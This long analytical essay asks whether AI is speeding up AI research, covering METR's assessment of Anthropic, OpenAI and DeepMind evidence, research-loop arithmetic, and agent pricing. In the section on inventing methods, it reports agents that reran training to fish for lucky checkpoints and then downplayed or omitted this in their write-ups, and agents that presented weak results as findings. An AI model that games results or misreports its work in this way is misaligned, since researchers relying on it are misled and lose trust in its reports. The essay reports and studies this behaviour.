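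Staff later reported larger gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats with scepticism one such claim, a fourfold gain from Anthropic's Mythos model, because a real gain of that size would call for radically shorter forecasts. It recommends that Anthropic define precisely what it is measuring, give the views of named leaders, and ideally let a third party conduct the survey. A fourfold gain could mean that people finish the same tasks in a quarter of the time, or that they finish four times as many tasks, most of them minor.

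By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting even larger effects. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, gives the polls somewhat more weight. Her reason, given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), is that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves.

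### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by starting from the finished models. If AI helps with research, the models should improve faster, whatever the staff believe and however much code they write. The assessment examines whether they have, and how much of the change is due to AI.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

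The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to try these models, but it learned their scores and when most employees gained access to them. A model may already be helping to build its successor before its public launch, and someone who follows only launches misses this period.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

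| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as Brinsa explains. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

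METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, but the second would have little effect on it.

The public models alone could also reflect steady progress with one unusually large step, the first Mythos model, instead of a faster trend. The unreleased models make this less likely because they continue the steeper line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison.

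Most of METR's team concluded, based partly on evidence that METR cannot publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The conclusion is therefore unlikely to reflect what METR hoped or assumed it would find.

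The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves better methods, and both people and agents can find those. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. METR thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026.

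On the simplest reading, the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the full doubling.

Anthropic's own estimates from the summer are close to this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, however, Anthropic said a speedup of more than two times was plausible, although its central estimate was just below two and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

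The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to respond when AI-driven progress passes certain speed thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

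METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the finding as no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR found this even though human review had slowed Anthropic's engineers, so a bottleneck in one step need not hold back the whole process. The finding covers only one company and the near future. METR's concern that the acceleration could compound is a separate question.

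### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore examine the reasoning behind the factor of 1.9, but not why METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI or how it looked for bottlenecks. These are the findings that matter most for the research loop, because the index alone does not separate the work of agents from that of newly hired researchers. The missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

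Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable in a race between developers, but it also gives companies the strongest reason to hide the most useful measurements of the loop.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

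Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from AI companies. METR's assessment improves on this because an outside team saw the original data and could reject the company's account of it. Outsiders do not yet have a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

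### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it is low if the model gives a high probability to whatever comes next. OpenAI used its own code as the test text and measured its base models, which have completed pretraining but not the later stages of training.

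In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute, would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction normally takes a much larger increase in compute. The loss record also does not rely on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, which is a weakness of Anthropic's index.

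The sevenfold figure is not comparable with Anthropic's factor of two because loss and index points are different units. The same reduction in loss can also bring a large gain in useful skills at one stage and a small one at another. We also can't tell from a falling loss alone whether agents caused it, since larger training runs and ideas from human researchers would lower it too. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

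OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The share of the company's research compute that goes to inference for coding has risen 100-fold. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow that much, so part of the increase reflects how little OpenAI used before. The figure also measures how much compute the company puts into agents, and more agent work does not necessarily produce better models.

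By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

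DeepMind's experience is a reason for caution about claims based on code alone, since a company can automate most of its programming without any visible change in the pace of its models' progress. It does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the two companies may use agents differently and measure progress with different indices.

A trend could also stay steady while AI contributes more, since agents may supply the extra research effort needed as improvements become harder to find. DeepMind's index would then look the same as if the company had hired more people instead of using AI.

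In an interview published on 29 November, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Agents may have begun to contribute more since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant the kind of help that keeps progress steady. His remark is weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time, and a later reading of that index would show whether the pace has changed.

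## Whether faster AI research can keep itself going

AI may have nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but that pace could still level off if the company stopped adding staff and chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the research loop had a little over half the strength needed to keep accelerating on its own, and was getting stronger. Their estimate depends on a few uncertain numbers, and replacing one of them with another published figure reverses the result.

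### What one more index point must bring

Cunningham and colleagues start from the condition that the loops acting on algorithmic progress must add up to more than 1. They rearrange it into three factors that AI companies could measure:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, the chips for their experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The numbers of human researchers and chips have also each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

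The last factor comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher, which works out to 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute (2.72 is the base of natural logarithms). The calculation assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does.

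The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. To gain a point without more chips, developers need algorithms that are about 15 per cent better. Because ideas get harder to find, they then need about 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving algorithms at the same percentage rate. If the new model adds exactly that much, progress continues at the same pace with the same staff and chips, and if it adds more, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to keep up the pace, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

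The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. With continuous compounding, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, divided by 16). Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

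### How firm the two percentages are

The return to research is the easiest input to challenge, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table holds the other inputs fixed, with research effort tripling every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
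| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. There is a case for using this estimate because it includes later stages of training, while the tripling covers only pretraining.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute spent on coding agents would imply much faster growth, but nobody outside the companies knows how large that share is. If effort grew tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be 32 per cent. The ratio of the two growth rates also gives the true return only while algorithms improve at a steady rate, and they may no longer be doing so at Anthropic.

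The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. The calculation also combines an uplift from Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would be smaller if Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8.

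An uplift for researchers also overstates the gain in total research effort, because researchers are only one input. By one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and most of the rest was compute. Suppose labour and experiments count equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experiments. Researchers working four times as fast would then only double total effort, and the gain per point would fall from 9 to 4 per cent.

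Experiments that give researchers models of different strength could replace surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes one such pilot. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This would exceed 15 per cent per ECI point only if fewer than four points separate the models, or fewer than two if labour supplies half of research effort. The pilot covers a single task with a clear score, the kind of work at which agents do best.

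### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra starts from METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. She then works out, in three steps, how much faster the researchers must be working if AI caused the doubling.

The first step is to separate progress that comes from algorithms from progress that comes from training compute. Suppose that algorithms used to supply 60 units of progress a year and growth in training compute supplied 40. If total progress doubles to 200 while compute still supplies 40, algorithms must supply 160, or about 2.7 times as much as before. If algorithms originally supplied 80 units and compute 20, algorithms must now supply 180, or 2.25 times as much. *My picture of the present in AI* gives 60% to 80% as the plausible range for algorithms' original share. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the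 size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

In the second step, labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root example above. If the number of chips for experiments stays the same, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and making them improve three times as fast takes nine times as much. This gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic hires at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. That is close to the twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls.

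Tenfold uplift increases output more than making a team ten times as large, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely do ten times as much valuable work as one. Cotra compares this uplift to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that an engineering speed-up of 1.6 times makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's assumptions give nearly the same result. Algorithmic progress becomes 1.26 times as fast (the square root of 1.6), and if algorithms supply 60 to 80 per cent of progress, overall progress becomes 1.16 to 1.21 times as fast. The two estimates make similar assumptions, so their agreement doesn't really test either one.

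Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace doubled, AI itself sped up progress by about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first two steps then require an uplift of only 3.5 to 4.7. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3, which would not surprise METR, an uplift of 2 is enough. If it is 3, the other end of METR's range, and AI again supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.4. AI's own speed-up would then be about 2.1 times, and the required uplift about 6 to 8.

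Cotra's equal weights matter as much. Anthropic, in a passage that Redwood Research quotes, estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Staff were reporting fourfold gains, so the required uplift would be about 40-fold. This fits Cotra's first step if labour's weight in research is only about a quarter, rather than the half she gives it. On that view, a tenfold uplift would fall well short of explaining a doubled pace.

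### If the speed-up compounds

The more capable AI becomes, the more it should speed up the people who improve it. Cotra considers this a reasonable default expectation, and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The time can become so short for the same reason as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own design. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time developers make as much progress as once took a year. The doublings then take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and all of them together fit into a year.

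This changes if new ideas become harder to find. If each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the previous one, every doubling takes six months. The pace still rises quickly, but the doublings no longer come closer together. If each requires three times as much progress as the last, the doublings take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and the acceleration fades. METR measured roughly one doubling, which is not enough to distinguish between these cases.

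The ECI scores provide a rough check on which case is more likely. The table spreads each uplift over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so that it can be compared with the 15 per cent threshold.

| Uplift for researchers | Labour supplies all research effort | Labour supplies half | Labour supplies a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| 10 times | 14.4% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
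| 12 times | 15.5% | 7.8% | 5.2% |

Only one entry reaches the threshold, and it depends on treating a gain for researchers as a gain in all research effort. If labour supplies half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, a tenfold uplift comes to 7 per cent per point. The true figures should be lower still, because the models behind the larger uplifts are newer than Opus 4.8 and probably score higher, which would spread the uplift over more points. Over 25 points, for instance, a twelvefold uplift would come to about 10 per cent per point even in the first column. A doubled pace is possible even if the loop is below the threshold, because the loop can still multiply growth that comes from new staff and chips.

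However, these are averages since early 2025, and the latest ECI points may have added much more uplift than the first ones. Lifland and colleagues conclude that each recent point must have added more than the one before. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold uplift would pass the threshold if it took fewer than about seven points, or fewer than about three and a half if labour supplies half of research effort. The two uplift figures come from differently worded surveys, so this calculation would be unreliable even with an exact score for each model.

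Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. The forecast does not depend on compounding, because extending the recent pace in a straight line, without further acceleration, already gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

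Their more detailed model does include compounding, and it gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI provides a 1.7-fold speed-up. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. The early date therefore comes from simulations they had recently considered unlikely, and they have not established why the model was wrong. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but it assumes that software progress can keep accelerating on its own.

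### Chips, scale, data and harder ideas

Cotra's square-root rule assumes that researchers can make up for scarce experiments by thinking more carefully about which ones to run. If they can do this only to a limited extent, much of the uplift is wasted. For example, if research output instead equals 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/experiments), with both inputs starting at 1, ten times as much labour raises output to only 1.8, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule. Without more experiments, no amount of labour can raise output above 2.

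Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out from differences in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. It is also unclear whether larger models need larger experiments. AI companies could learn more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

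A compute bottleneck would matter a great deal because experiments use so much compute. By one estimate, they took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, which is evidence against a hard limit at present. But the number of chips was also growing during that period, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to work without more chips.

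Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they bring much benefit. Hans Gundlach and co-authors estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until compute also increases.

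If the real relationship resembles this, the 6.5 in the calibration overstates what better algorithms can do with a fixed stock of chips, and the true threshold is above 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for this bias towards large scale conclusive, but its cause is unsettled. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever more compute and so had little reason to look for others. If the stock of chips stopped growing, people and agents could search for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do.

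The evidence on data is mixed. Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. A gain from filtering comes only once, so a loop that relied on it would soon weaken. But Anson Ho and co-authors find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. Agents could also help build new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which developers can expand more easily than the stock of human writing.

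In one direct test, an agent also ran short of new ideas. METR researchers had it speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Its first improvements were cheap, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the easy ones soon run out. The agent's result comes from a single run on a well-explored problem. At a company, each new model might find ideas that the previous one missed, and Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

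### Whether agents can invent methods

The NanoGPT task has a single score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage after pretraining. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. As the benchmark, it chose a recent method developed by people that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

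GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. This figure accounts for Sol's method making training much slower; without that correction, it would be 35 per cent. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who used such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

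The test is demanding because published methods are the successful ones, and most human attempts would presumably also fall short. It also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the paper that introduced the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and it searched the code it had been given for the method's abbreviation. Its result is evidence of memory and engineering skill more than of invention. Neither model matched the original paper's result despite this advantage, so agents still had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

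Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on whole research projects. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

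The agents did all the engineering without human help. They came up with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

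Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the model or software probably does not explain them. The researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

Salvaggio cites these failures to argue that stronger performance on automatically checked tasks does not bring the other abilities that self-improvement needs. The tests are still compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, since people there can supply the ideas and leave the engineering to agents. Human judgement then becomes the slowest part of the work. If choosing directions and judging results still takes a tenth of researchers' old working time, even infinitely fast agents cannot make them more than ten times as productive.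 A twelvefold uplift requires that share to be no more than about 8 per cent, and doubling the uplift would require no more than about 4 per cent.

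## Falling prices and the demand for agent work

Unlike the research loop, which runs inside a few AI companies, the price loop involves everyone who pays for agents. When agent work gets cheaper, people give agents more of it, and heavier use can help lower the price further. The strength of this loop depends first on which price one follows, because some prices have fallen more than fivefold a year while others have risen.

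### Four prices

Companies that run models usually charge by the token, a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The price of a token does not show what a job costs, as an invented example illustrates.

| | Last year's agent | This year's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $3 |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
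| Cost per successful task | $5 | $3.33 |

The token price has halved, but each attempt costs 50 per cent more because the newer agent reads and writes more text. A successful task is still a third cheaper because fewer attempts fail. That saving assumes customers can spot failures for free. If someone spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, a successful task costs $30 with the old agent and about $14 with the new one. Tokens make up less than a quarter of that $14.

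Two more prices differ in which models they track. The price of a fixed benchmark score is the price of the cheapest model that reaches that score at a given time, even if stronger models exist. The price of the best work available is the price of the strongest model at that time, even if it does jobs that no earlier model could do.

### How fast each price has moved

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in February 2025. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices halved about every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, with no clear trend among the most expensive. These trends fit the data loosely. Du also sorts models into tiers by price, which hides part of the fall because a strong model that is cheap enough counts in a lower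 tier.

The average price customers pay per token has fallen much more slowly than the price of a given level of capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most companies' models. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the average price paid per token fell by 17 per cent a year. For models of equal capability, speed and other features, it fell by 71 per cent a year, or about 3.4-fold. The two rates differ because buyers kept spending part of the saving on better models.

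Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. Zhang and colleagues find that list prices changed in only 3.5 per cent of weekly observations, and that increases were as common as cuts for heavily used models. Capability gets cheaper mainly because companies release new models that offer more for the money.

The price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, though the software estimate rests on only 21 observations. These figures cover the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the yearly factor was a little over half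 as large.

High scores became cheaper faster than low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier study estimated that token prices at equal performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to newer models using more tokens, which comparing token prices does not account for.

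The price of coding may have fallen even faster. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* analyses tests that include WeirdML, in which models write code and revise it after feedback. GPT-4's 2023 score cost about $0.60 per task, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 later matched it for about $0.0014. Halving every two months would mean a 64-fold fall each year, so a single yearly rate for "the price of AI" hides large differences between tasks.

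Researchers have measured the cost of a successful task less often. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Erol and co-authors in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Both sets contain short questions with known answers, unlike a coding job that takes hours.

Longer jobs also use more tokens than they used to. Zhang and colleagues report that the average coding-agent request on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. If the price per token followed the platform's average trend, each request would cost about 2.6 times as much as in March. The actual increase in cost is probably smaller, because providers charge much less for text that an agent sends repeatedly. The larger requests may also have completed more work, which token counts do not measure.

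Meanwhile, the best AI work has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the strongest models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each new generation of frontier models also starts at a high token price. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* points out that OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model launched at $60 per million tokens, the same price as GPT-3.

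Some of the apparent progress in AI reflects higher spending on running the models. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the GPQA-Diamond test fixed, scores rose only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the model.

### The hourly cost of an agent

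In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He divided the cost of a task at the agent's 50 per cent time horizon by the time a person would need to do it. If the horizon and the cost of such a task both double, the agent is as competitive with people as before. If the horizon doubles but the cost triples, the agent can do longer tasks but costs more for each hour of human work.

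Ord calculated hourly rates from a METR chart of agents' performance against cost. Agents were cheap on tasks well within their ability and much more expensive near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human software engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the limit of its ability, and failed half of its attempts at that length.

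Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord regarded this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost at the limit of agents' ability was rising. If so, the horizons in METR's trend would increasingly exceed what makes economic sense. The chart included only a few models, and some of the OpenAI prices it used were estimates. Ord had not yet plotted hourly cost against release date, which would test the claim directly.

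Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new and harder tasks can be expensive at first. It mainly objects that Ord's analysis covers only models that were among the best when they came out, so it cannot show how much cheaper the same ability later became. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

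Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of AI ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. Developers can lower prices by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and using better chips. If rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first agent able to do it, the same job two years later would cost $500 if prices fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

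This trend may not last, since very small models might never become good general agents. It may also look better on benchmarks than in ordinary work, because models trained to imitate stronger ones do unusually well on tests and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right because Ord tracks the cost of the newest abilities, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability. Suppose the best agent now costs $120 per hour of human work replaced, the hourly cost of the newest abilities rises by half each year, and any given ability then becomes five times cheaper every year.

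| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest jobs possible now | $120 | $24 | $4.80 |
| Hardest jobs possible in one year | – | $180 | $36 |
| Hardest jobs possible in two years | – | – | $270 |

The hardest jobs agents can do get more expensive each year (the diagonal), but the price of any given job falls (each row). If a person costs $120 an hour, next year's hardest jobs become competitive on price about three months after agents can first do them, and the following year's hardest jobs take about six months. The work agents can do at a competitive price would keep getting harder, but at about four fifths of the pace of the hardest work they can do at any price. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why forecasting adoption requires forecasting prices as well as time horizons.

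### Elasticity and the Jevons effect

The effect of a lower price on use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Economists usually write it as a negative number, but only its size matters for the loop. For a large price cut, use grows by the size of the cut raised to the power of the elasticity. A tenfold cut has these effects:

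| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 times | 40% of its old level |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 2.5 times |

Cheaper agents lead to wider use at any price elasticity of demand above zero, but customers spend more in total only if the elasticity is above 1. Total spending matters because it pays for chips and research. With an elasticity of 0.6, agents could spread through the economy while the companies that run them earned less revenue.

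An elasticity above 1 can also produce the Jevons effect, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. If competition keeps prices equal to costs, a more efficient model increases the total use of computing power only when the elasticity of demand is above 1.

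Suppose better software cuts the chip time for each job to a tenth, and the price falls by the same proportion. With an elasticity of 0.6, customers order about four times as many jobs, which need only 40 per cent of the original chip time. With an elasticity of 1.4, they order about 25 times as many jobs, which need 2.5 times the original chip time. If the price instead falls because the provider accepts a smaller profit, each job takes as much chip time as before, so with an elasticity of 0.6, total chip time rises about fourfold.

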